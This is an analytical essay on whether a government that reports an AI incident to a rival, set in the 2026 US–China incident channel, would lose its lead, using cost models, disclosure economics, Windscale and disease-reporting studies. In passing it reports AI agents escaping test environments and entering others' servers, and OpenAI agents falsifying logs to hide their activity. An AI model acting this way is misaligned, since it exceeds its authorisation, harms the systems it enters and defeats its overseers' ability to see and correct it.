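# Whether admitting an AI incident would cost a state its position in an AI race

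## What a state would admit, and to whom

When an advanced AI system causes or nearly causes serious damage, the government of the country where the system runs has to decide whom to tell. The decision is harder when a rival is racing to build the same technology, because admitting the incident could bring demands to halt AI development at home while the rival carries on. Officials in Washington and Beijing have had a practical reason to think about this since September 2026, when their governments agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents.

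In a hypothetical case, a company in country A is testing several hundred AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computer networks without a person directing each step. Over a weekend, the agents get out of their test environment and into the servers of a port operator in country B, A's main rival in AI. They copy some files and change a few access settings, but no ships are delayed. The company's engineers find the traffic on Monday, shut the agents down and call a ministry in A. Nobody in B appears to have noticed, and the ministry has to decide whether to tell B's government.

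The break-in is an *AI incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system malfunctions, acts outside its authorisation or is misused, and serious harm follows or nearly follows. A's government makes a *report* if it notifies B's government, and the two may keep the report confidential. *Public disclosure* makes an incident known to everyone, and can come from a company, a government or a newspaper. *Concealment* occurs when a government withholds or delays a report on an incident it knows about. A ministry that was never told about the incident has therefore concealed nothing, although B's government could not tell this from the silence alone.

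The agents ran on a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at the time. A's *national programme* is all the frontier AI development in the country, whether by private companies or the state, so the term may cover several competing firms. A's *lead* is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of B's. The ministry fears that a report will lead to a *pause*, a temporary halt to training or deploying models that a company may choose or a government may order, or to a *slowdown*, a deliberate reduction in speed. Either could shorten A's lead, and would do so faster if B's companies are *drafting*, progressing more quickly or cheaply by copying, buying or learning from what A's companies have already produced.

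### Three audiences

The audience the ministry has in mind is B's government, which has no power to stop anything in A and urgently needs to know whether the intrusion was an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November 2026, in an article that The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

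A's own public and legislature, however, can bring about a pause, by passing a law or by making it too politically damaging for the government to refuse one. Some US legislators already want a pause, without a government admission to prompt them. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control of the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Congress can also complicate an administration's policy more slowly, through hearings, investigations and oversight, as Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). She was speaking of China policy generally, and she expected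 White House decisions to remain influential.

Other countries are the third audience. Some may be victims, if the agents in the invented case went through servers in country C on their way to the port. Others may want a say in how the world governs AI, and could use an admitted incident to argue for one. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An American official deciding whether to report an incident to Beijing therefore has some reason to consider who else will read the report.

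News of an incident spreads beyond the audience that first receives it. B's government may keep A's report confidential, or it may publish the report to embarrass A, in which case A's legislature learns of the incident from the foreign press. A company may publish first, so that the rival and the home public learn of the incident at the same time, before the government reports it. A third country may also detect the intrusion and announce it. Something like this happened in 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-data portal. VOA attributes the news to Australia, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the intrusion. Neither mentions a notice from the US government.

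A government that reports an incident confidentially can't be sure that only its chosen audience will learn of it. It also can't be sure that saying nothing will keep the incident secret, because the company, the victim and anyone else who saw the traffic can each disclose it.

### The company usually knows first

A government can report only what it knows, and the company that runs the system has the logs and the engineers who can read them. Even the company may be slow to understand what has happened. For example, VOA, citing Reuters, says the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

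Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then, he said, could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The arrangement that Washington proposed in September does little to address company reporting. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists private-sector involvement as a key element missing from it.

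In the invented case, B hears of the break-in only after several decisions. An engineer has to recognise the traffic as serious, and the company has to tell the ministry despite any commercial reasons for keeping quiet. Officials then have to judge the event grave enough to report, and someone with authority has to send the message. If no message comes, B cannot tell whether A's government does not know about the break-in, thinks it trivial or is hiding it. A country with a weak domestic reporting duty can therefore look dishonest to its rival without having concealed anything. It can also keep the duty weak on purpose, so that its officials rarely know enough to have to decide whether to tell the rival.

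### The US–China incident channel

The two countries in the AI race are the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Observers generally place the United States ahead because its best models are somewhat stronger than China's and because it restricts China's access to the most advanced chips.

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed an alert system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented it as a means of communication, well short of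 a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. A day after the meeting, China had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Acceptance came with Xi's state visit to Washington. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet that lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents (the *incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though elsewhere the word usually means a system far more capable than any human. The White House announced both on 25 September. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), followed on 26 September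 and has the same two elements, with "AI" in place of "SI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so as far as outsiders can tell the channel rests on two parallel announcements.

Trump agreed to the channel while resisting anything that might slow American companies. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks were more measured and stressed keeping AI under human control. The US government,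 at least, agreed to send warnings but had already made clear that it did not want them to lead to restraint.

Sources disagree about how many times the dialogue has met. China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that He and Bessent had held the first session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, described the November talks as the first. The White House's own phrase, "next exchange", fits the Chinese account better.

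In prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either topic. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

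Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit. The main AI result, Bessent told CNBC the next day, was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. None of these accounts mentions a new step on the incident channel.

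A single report from about 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, put the next session of the dialogue on 27 November. There appears to have been no public confirmation that it took place. As of December 2026, there is also no public sign that the channel is working or that either government has used it. No state is publicly known to have formally notified another of a serious AI incident of its own, though a confidential report could have escaped notice. Claims about how much a report would harm a state's position in the AI race therefore rely on indirect evidence from company disclosures in 2026, formal models of races, and the behaviour of states after accidents with other technologies.

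### What the two governments have left undefined

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Analysts have suggested quite different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, according to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Bessent's proposal of 20 September used national security as the threshold.

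Whether A would have to report the port case depends on which trigger is chosen. The case meets Triolo's, since the agents entered foreign servers without permission, but probably not Chan's, because the port kept running. Whether it threatens national security depends on which files the agents copied and on who decides, which under the present arrangement would presumably be A's own government. A high threshold lets that government stay silent about near misses without breaking its word, while a low one would require it to report many events that B might never have discovered.

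Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. But in the first hours after an intrusion, B may have only A's word for whether it was an accident or an attack.

The two governments also have not said whether an alert would go to Bessent and He, to technical specialists or to the military. Bessent and He, who lead the trade talks, have so far been in charge of the dialogue too, and the Chinese commerce ministry places the dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thought that an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, which requires someone on the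 other side to answer. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

For a government afraid of losing its lead, the largest gap concerns what follows an alert. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about what either side should do after a warning. No published term requires the reporting state to pause the work that caused the incident or protects it from a demand to do so. No published term requires the receiving state to keep the report confidential either, though Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The ministry in country A would have to decide about the port without knowing whether it would have to pause its work or whether its report would stay confidential.

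## The argument that reporting would cost the lead

Because there is no agreed rule about what follows an alert, an official in A's ministry has a serious argument for keeping quiet about the port. Suppose the ministry sends the report and B's government leaks it. A's legislature demands a halt to the work that produced the agents, and A's government gives in while B's companies keep training. By the time A's companies resume, B has closed much of the gap in a technology that A expects to decide which country is stronger.

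### Six assumptions

The argument has six steps, and each rests on an assumption that could be false.

1. *The report becomes known.* The official assumes that B won't keep the report confidential, or that somebody in A will leak it, so that it reaches the legislators and voters who could force a halt.
2. *The news creates pressure to stop.* Legislators could respond to the break-in with an inquiry, a fine or a stricter testing rule. The official assumes that they will demand a halt.
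3. *The pressure produces a pause.* This assumes that A's government will give way, or that the company will stop work before anyone orders it to. A government that has promised never to slow down might simply refuse.
4. *The rival does not pause.* B has just learned that agents much like its own can break out of a test environment. The official assumes that B will treat this as A's problem and carry on.
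5. *The lead shrinks.* B's companies have to make progress while A's stand still. If they have been drafting, a pause in A also cuts off some of what they copy.
6. *The lost lead matters greatly.* A difference of a few months has to change something important, such as the military balance or which country first builds a system that no one else can match.

The conclusion follows only if all six steps are true. If B keeps the report to itself, or if both countries pause, A loses little or nothing by reporting. But the official doesn't have to be certain of any step. A moderate chance of a large loss may outweigh the benefit of reassuring B about an intrusion that B hasn't noticed, and A can't take a report back. The argument leaves out what A would lose by staying silent if B found the traffic itself.

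### The expected cost in months

A simple product captures the first five steps:

expected cost of a report, in months of lead = q × D × r

Here q is the chance that the report brings a pause, D is the length of the pause in months, and r is the rival's rate of catching up during it, in months of lead per month of pause. With q = 0.5, D = 3 and r = 0.8, the expected cost is

0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 months.

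These numbers are illustrative, since we have no public record of such reports from which to estimate q. The 1.2 months is an average of two equally likely outcomes, losing nothing and losing 2.4 months.

The probability q is the product of the probabilities of the first three steps, each given the steps before it. For q to reach 0.5, the official has to put each of them at about 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 0.51. If each step is only as likely as not, q falls to 0.125 and the expected loss of lead to 0.3 months, or about nine days. A pause counts towards q only if telling B causes it. It doesn't count if the company in the port case has already suspended the project, or if a newspaper would have had the story within a week anyway.

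The rate r is 1 if B gains a full month on A for every month that A pauses, and 0 if B pauses too. It falls below 1 if B's progress depends partly on A's. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to work from. The rate could also rise above 1 if some of A's best engineers left for B during the pause.

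The effect on A's lead over B also depends on how much of A's national programme stops. Suppose the company behind the break-in is one month ahead of the next-best company in A. If only that company pauses, for three months, and the runner-up continues at its usual pace, A's lead shrinks by about one month, which makes r about a third. The lead would shrink far more if every company in A stopped, so the official's argument is most convincing for an incident alarming enough to cause a national halt.

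### If being first decides everything

The formula leaves out the sixth step, which concerns how much a month of lead is worth. If every month is worth about the same, losing 1.2 months may be acceptable to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding with B. But someone who believes that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system wins outright will care only about which country builds it first.

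Suppose A is two months ahead and the finish is close. If the pause happens, A loses 2.4 months and B finishes first by about twelve days. Reporting therefore gives A an even chance of losing everything. With a lead of six months, the same pause leaves A 3.6 months ahead and, on the same winner-takes-all assumption, A loses nothing. In reality, no government knows exactly how large its lead is or where the finish lies, so a report would shift the odds. If it raised B's chance of finishing first by even five percentage points, an official who equated losing with the end of A's independence would think nothing in the port case worth that risk.

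The same reasoning would justify hiding almost any incident and refusing almost any safety measure that took a week. It also depends on the assumption that A wins if it finishes first. Few people would say A had won if it couldn't control the system it built, and agents that have escaped their operators' control are some evidence that A might finish first with such a system.

### Who holds the premises

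Trump stated the winner-takes-all premise on 13 September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. The day before, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him as saying "we won't allow that to happen", though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

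Bessent gave a more limited reason for staying ahead. The Straits Times reports that in his November CNBC interview he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. A defensive lead is useful every month, whether or not the race has a finish, so the calculation in months fits Bessent's view better than the all-or-nothing one. The case for secrecy is much stronger on Trump's view, at least when the lead is small.

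It is possible to think a Chinese lead in AI very dangerous and still want a slowdown, as Amodei does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay he called China "the country with the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI and wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him. His company, Anthropic, likewise holds in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Yet in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to deliberately slow the rate at which the best models improve.

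Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Martin was writing about American companies, but the official in A expects the same of B's government. Martin also points to a financial cost unrelated to China. AI stocks fell in the week of Amodei's essay, and forecasters expect AI investment to reach as much as 2.5 per cent of US GDP next year, so a government might dread a pause even if it had no rival.

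In an earlier interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, basically nothing would stop both from pushing on without very strong evidence of danger. A serious incident might be such evidence, but B can't act on it unless A or somebody else tells B what happened. The official's own silence would therefore help make the fourth assumption true.

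The premises are also common outside government. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative, popular among American policymakers and think tanks, in which whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) wins, because it will use that advantage for strategic gain. Executives have promoted similar ideas. Alexandr Wang, whose November essay warned of losing control of AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

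Chinese leaders, including Xi, have been less blunt than Trump. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China "very much sees it as a race". But in July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran reports. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute doubts that there is a single prize. "AI isn't the moon landing," she told MyJoyOnline's reporter, and China could gain enormous leverage by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous even if the United States led at the frontier. If she is right, a month or two at the frontier would matter fairly little.

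In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects an argument similar to the official's, but about regulation in general. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief rests on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a durable lead, that oversight seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes the country safer on balance. He argues instead that AI capabilities spread within months, that well-designed rules often help companies, and that a race without safeguards gives adversaries dangerous capabilities and ends with systems that nobody can control.

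Not all of his objections apply to incident reports. Clear rules may attract investment, as he argues, but a pause stops work by definition, so it is harder to claim that a pause has no downside. His point about capabilities spreading can support either side. If A will lose its lead within months whatever it does, then by reporting it gives up only what it was about to lose. But B can also close a narrow gap during a short pause. His objection about safety applies with little change, since a lead protects A only if A can control what it has built.

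In the statements above, Trump, Bessent and Amodei were talking about slowing down or falling behind, not about whether to notify Beijing of an incident. The worry about reporting is a plausible inference from their premises, but someone can accept those premises and still support reporting. Bessent, for example, insists on the American lead and also proposed the alert system to China. Perhaps he sees little risk that an alert would lead to a pause, or expects the United States to keep control over which incidents it reports.

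### Windscale, 1957

The British government once held back findings about a nuclear accident because it feared for the country's technological standing. On 10 October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside and beyond.

The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was then trying to revive nuclear cooperation with the United States. Andrew Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that a 1946 American law had cut it off and made passing on restricted nuclear data punishable by death. Six days before the fire, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Washington suddenly felt vulnerable. Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts, and flew over for talks later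 that month. Eisenhower promised to encourage "close and fruitful collaboration" between the allies' scientists, but Congress still had to change the law.

Meanwhile Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, ran an inquiry into the fire. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits in nine days, according to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the operators had heated the reactor a second time too soon and too quickly, and it strongly criticised technical and organisational failings. Macmillan decided against publishing the report, and officials tried hard to recover every circulating copy.

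There is reasonable evidence about Macmillan's motive. Daxue Sun, an engineer at the company that now runs the site, quotes him as writing that publication might "put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree" to Eisenhower's proposal. Sun gives no source, but the Atomic Energy Authority, which had operated the reactor, gave a similar explanation when the papers came out thirty years later. Its secretary, Mark Baker, said the guidance came from "a high political level" and mainly concerned how full disclosure would affect American perceptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. Embarrassment at home may also have played a part. The same papers record that Macmillan ordered a rewrite after members of the Authority raised concerns about the findings.

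Macmillan publicly acknowledged the fire itself. On 8 November he presented Parliament with a White Paper containing "a less technical version" of Penney's report, prepared by Penney's committee, the committee's findings on the protection of workers and the public, and comments from an independent medical committee. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, he said that he was anxious to give the country "the fullest possible information". He also told MPs that there was no evidence of significant harm to "any person, animal or property", although the authorities had been destroying milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland. An annex explained why the civil power stations then under construction were safe, which mattered commercially because, as one MP noted, Britain hoped to export them.

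American officials learned more than the British public did. The Los Angeles Times reports that members of a US atomic energy team received information from the original inquiry. Robin Cook, a Labour politician, complained in 1988 that the government had trusted the Americans with facts it would not share with its own people. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep the findings from the Americans, unless the Americans who worried Macmillan were in Congress. Nuclear officials could receive the findings in confidence, but a published report would also have reached the legislators whose votes he needed.

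Britain got most of what it wanted. Congress amended the law at the end of June 1958, and on 3 July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange nuclear weapons designs and provided for the sale of a submarine reactor to Britain. Macmillan called the outcome "the great prize". The US Secretary of State had told him that the amendments were satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

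*The Story of How Britain Got Nuclear Weapons*, in The National Interest, presents this as a success for secrecy. In its account, the government suppressed the accident so that the Americans wouldn't learn how close Britain had come to disaster, and Macmillan got his cooperation. The information that reached the US team undermines the first part of that account. Cooperation did follow the secrecy, but it has good explanations that don't involve Windscale. Brown credits Sputnik, American fears about the US deterrent and Macmillan's handling of Eisenhower, and never mentions the fire. Britain had also tested a true hydrogen bomb on the day the White Paper appeared, and the amended US law opened weapons data only to allies that had made substantial progress by themselves. Publication might still have lost Macmillan votes in Congress, but we can't know how many.

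Macmillan's fear was therefore real, whether or not it was justified, but it differed from that of the official in A's ministry. Macmillan was afraid of losing help from the United States, a prospective partner, while the official feared having to stop work as a rival caught up. The two Windscale reactors stopped producing plutonium anyway. The damaged one never ran again, and Britain soon judged the undamaged one unsafe and closed it, thirty years before Penney's full report became public.

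## The argument that hiding an incident costs more

The argument for reporting is that the break-in will probably come out anyway, and that both B and A's own public will react more harshly if A has hidden it than if A has admitted it. In the meantime, A gets no help and other countries remain exposed to the same fault. Macmillan's government held back Penney's full report for thirty years, and Britain still got its agreement with the Americans. An official in A who wants to say nothing about the port is counting on similar luck, which on this argument is rare.

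The port operator's staff may notice the changed access settings during a routine check. One of the company's engineers, or an official they called, might also resign later and talk to a journalist.

If B finds the traffic itself, it learns that A's agents were in its port and that A said nothing, as A would also have done after a deliberate attack. A's legislators would want to know what else the ministry had hidden, and might refuse to let the work resume until an inquiry had finished. The pause could then last much longer than the engineers needed to fix the fault.

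Silence can do harm even if nobody finds out. A's engineers can see what their agents sent, but only the port operator can search its servers for anything the agents left behind, such as a stolen password or a program that is still running. B's companies may also be testing their agents in much the same way. In 2026 a single problem at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, affected several companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected AI laboratories in late July. A warning from A could likewise prevent an accident in B that might have harmed A. An official who thought only about the lead might prefer to let B have its accident, but could not be sure that the damage would stay in B.

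The historical evidence for this argument is biased because incidents that governments successfully hid don't appear in any history. The known cases therefore make concealment look less successful than it is.

### The break-even chance of exposure

With an even chance of a three-month pause, and B catching up at 0.8 months per month, a report cost A an expected 1.2 months of lead. The same method gives a cost for hiding. Let c be the probability that the incident comes out although A has concealed it. Suppose that exposure then brings a pause with probability 0.8, and that this pause lasts six months because people are angrier. The expected cost of hiding is

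c × 0.8 × 6 × 0.8 = 3.84c months.

This equals 1.2 months when c is 1.2 ÷ 3.84, or about 0.31. If the official thinks the chance of exposure is higher than 31 per cent, the expected loss from hiding is larger than the loss from reporting. These inputs are invented, like those for reporting, so we should check how far the threshold moves when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Cost of reporting (months) | Cost of hiding (months) | Hiding costs more if c is above |
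|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | 3.84c | 31% |
| A report brings a pause with probability 0.125 | 0.3 | 3.84c | 8% |
| A report brings a pause with probability 0.8 | 1.92 | 3.84c | 50% |
| The pause after exposure lasts twelve months | 1.2 | 7.68c | 16% |
| The pause after exposure lasts three months | 1.2 | 1.92c | 63% |
| B slows down after a report, halving its rate of catching up | 0.6 | 3.84c | 16% |
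| Exposure brings the same pause as a report, with the same probability | 1.2 | 1.2c | never |

The threshold does not depend on how fast B catches up, provided that rate is the same in both cases. Two officials who disagree about the rate should therefore still agree on the threshold, although they would disagree about how much is at stake.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that discovery brings a harsher reaction than admission. Without that assumption, as in the last row of the table, the official can only gain by hiding the break-in, because the worst outcome is the pause that a report might have brought anyway. The argument for reporting would then have to rely on two factors the formula leaves out, the help A forgoes by hiding the break-in and the danger that B mistakes it for an attack.

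An official who believes that the first country to finish wins everything would calculate differently. Suppose again that the finish is close and A is two months ahead. If A reports the incident, it has a 50 per cent chance of a pause long enough to lose the race. If it hides the incident, that chance is 0.8c, so hiding is worse only if c is above 62.5 per cent. But with a lead of four months, A can survive the pause after a report, which sets it back 2.4 months, and can't survive the pause after exposure, which sets it back 4.8. Hiding is then worse if there is any chance of exposure before the finish. The winner-takes-all view therefore favours hiding an incident when the lead is very small, and reporting it when the lead is just large enough to absorb a short pause.

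A secret may not last if enough people know it, even if each of them is likely to keep it. If eight people or organisations each have an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the break-in, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, which is over the threshold in the original example. In practice they wouldn't act independently, because one order from the ministry might silence several of them, and one leak might encourage the rest.

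### When silence counts as bad news

The calculation assumes that B learns nothing from silence itself. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, independently showed that silence can reveal a great deal. Both consider sellers who know how good their product is and can choose to prove it. A sceptical buyer assumes that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide. Sellers of decent products therefore offer proof, and the buyer thinks even worse of those who don't.

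The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose B knows that A has had an incident but not how serious it was, and considers every severity from 0 to 100 equally likely. If A always stays silent, B assumes the average, 50. But then A would do better to report any incident milder than 50. Once B realises this, it takes silence to mean a severity between 50 and 100 and assumes 75, so A would do better to report anything milder than 75. Each time B raises its estimate, A has reason to report worse incidents, until A gains nothing from silence about even the worst possible incident. Economists call this *unravelling*.

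Unravelling depends on demanding conditions. B must know that there is something to report and draw the right conclusion from silence. A must be able to stay silent but not to lie, and reporting must do A no harm beyond what B learns. The last condition fails if a report might leak to A's legislature. A could also send B an accurate but incomplete report, saying that its agents had entered the port's servers but not that they had copied files, and B would have trouble checking it.

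Ronald Dye challenged the condition about B's knowledge in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He studied company managers who may or may not have private information about their firm's value. Investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so they can't treat silence as proof of the worst. Managers with bad enough news therefore stay silent.

A small adaptation of Dye's model shows how much this matters for incidents. Let p be the probability, in B's eyes, that A has had an incident that it knows about. Any severity from 0 to 100 is still equally likely if there was one, and no incident counts as 0. A reports only if the truth is milder than what B would infer from silence. In equilibrium, A reports incidents up to a severity of

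100 × (1 − √(1 − p²)) ÷ p

and hides everything worse. If B thinks an incident 20 per cent likely, the cut-off is about 10. It rises to 27 when p is 50 per cent and to 63 when p is 90 per cent, and only when B is certain does it reach 100, which is the unravelling result. With a low p, B would hear about trivial faults and never about the serious incidents that an incident channel is for.

In the port case, p is presumably low because B has no reason to suspect anything about that weekend. Over a year it would be much higher. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If A's ministry reported nothing for twelve months while A's companies were making disclosures like that, B would be foolish to believe that nothing had happened. But the ministry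 could still claim not to have known, unless companies had a strict duty to inform it. It could also call the incidents minor, unless the two governments had agreed on a definition.

### Disease outbreaks and trade bans

Governments that find a dangerous disease at home face a similar choice, and researchers have studied it in far more detail. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, modelled a country that has detected an outbreak and must decide whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). If it does, the WHO helps to contain the disease, but trading partners may impose sanctions to keep it out. The country reports if

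S ≤ (P₀ − P₁) × L

where S is the cost of the sanctions, P₀ is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without help, P₁ is the chance with help, and L is the country's own loss in an epidemic. If help cuts the chance from 50 to 20 per cent and an epidemic would cost 20 units, reporting is worth 6 units. A country that expects sanctions costing 10 will keep quiet.

Trading partners can change this by penalising a country they merely suspect. Suppose their restrictions on its exports already cost it 5 units. A report now adds only 5 units of sanctions, less than the 6 units that reporting is worth, so the country reports. Vietnam, for example, banned poultry imports from 16 countries in 2005 as a precaution against bird flu. The AI equivalent might be for B to block A's agents from its networks until it was satisfied that A was reporting incidents. However, a rival could easily use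 that as a pretext for protecting its own companies.

In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, the published version of the model, Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) also warn that better detection may not lead to more reporting. More reliable tests make a reported outbreak more convincing, so a country that reports one loses more trade. They are more hopeful about informal sources such as rumours, which publicise outbreaks and are less likely to discourage disclosure. The working paper also explores a way to restore unravelling. If the WHO could audit each country's risk and publish the result, the safest countries would ask for an audit to escape suspicion. Trading partners would then grow more suspicious of the rest, and the next safest would ask too. No international body can examine American and Chinese AI companies in that way.

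*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines how governments in 54 African countries reported meningitis between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia required visitors to be vaccinated, at about $55 a dose. Countries that sent pilgrims may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their citizens at the border. From 1996, a new international scheme gave countries an incentive to report outbreaks by supplying subsidised vaccine to those that did.

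Reporting changed in the direction the incentives favoured. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about six a year after the vaccine scheme began. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not show these changes. When the researchers used measles as a control, the rise remained clear, but the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became statistically weaker. They caution that observational data can't prove causation, and the WHO also standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine scheme started.

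The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but a country outside it could plausibly claim to have none. This is close to what Dye's argument would predict, since governments reported less where outsiders couldn't tell whether there was anything to report. An AI power that has already admitted many incidents is like a country in the belt, and one that has never admitted any can stay quiet more easily.

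A government may also be slow to report an outbreak because its laboratories are too poor to detect it. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tests both explanations, unwillingness and inability, using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. She finds evidence that unwillingness, and not just inability, delayed reports, and concludes that better surveillance won't be enough unless reporting also becomes less damaging politically and economically. Other states often respond to outbreaks with trade or travel restrictions. About a quarter of states imposed them over the H1N1 flu in 2009, and about as many did over Ebola in 2014, although the WHO says such measures add little protection.

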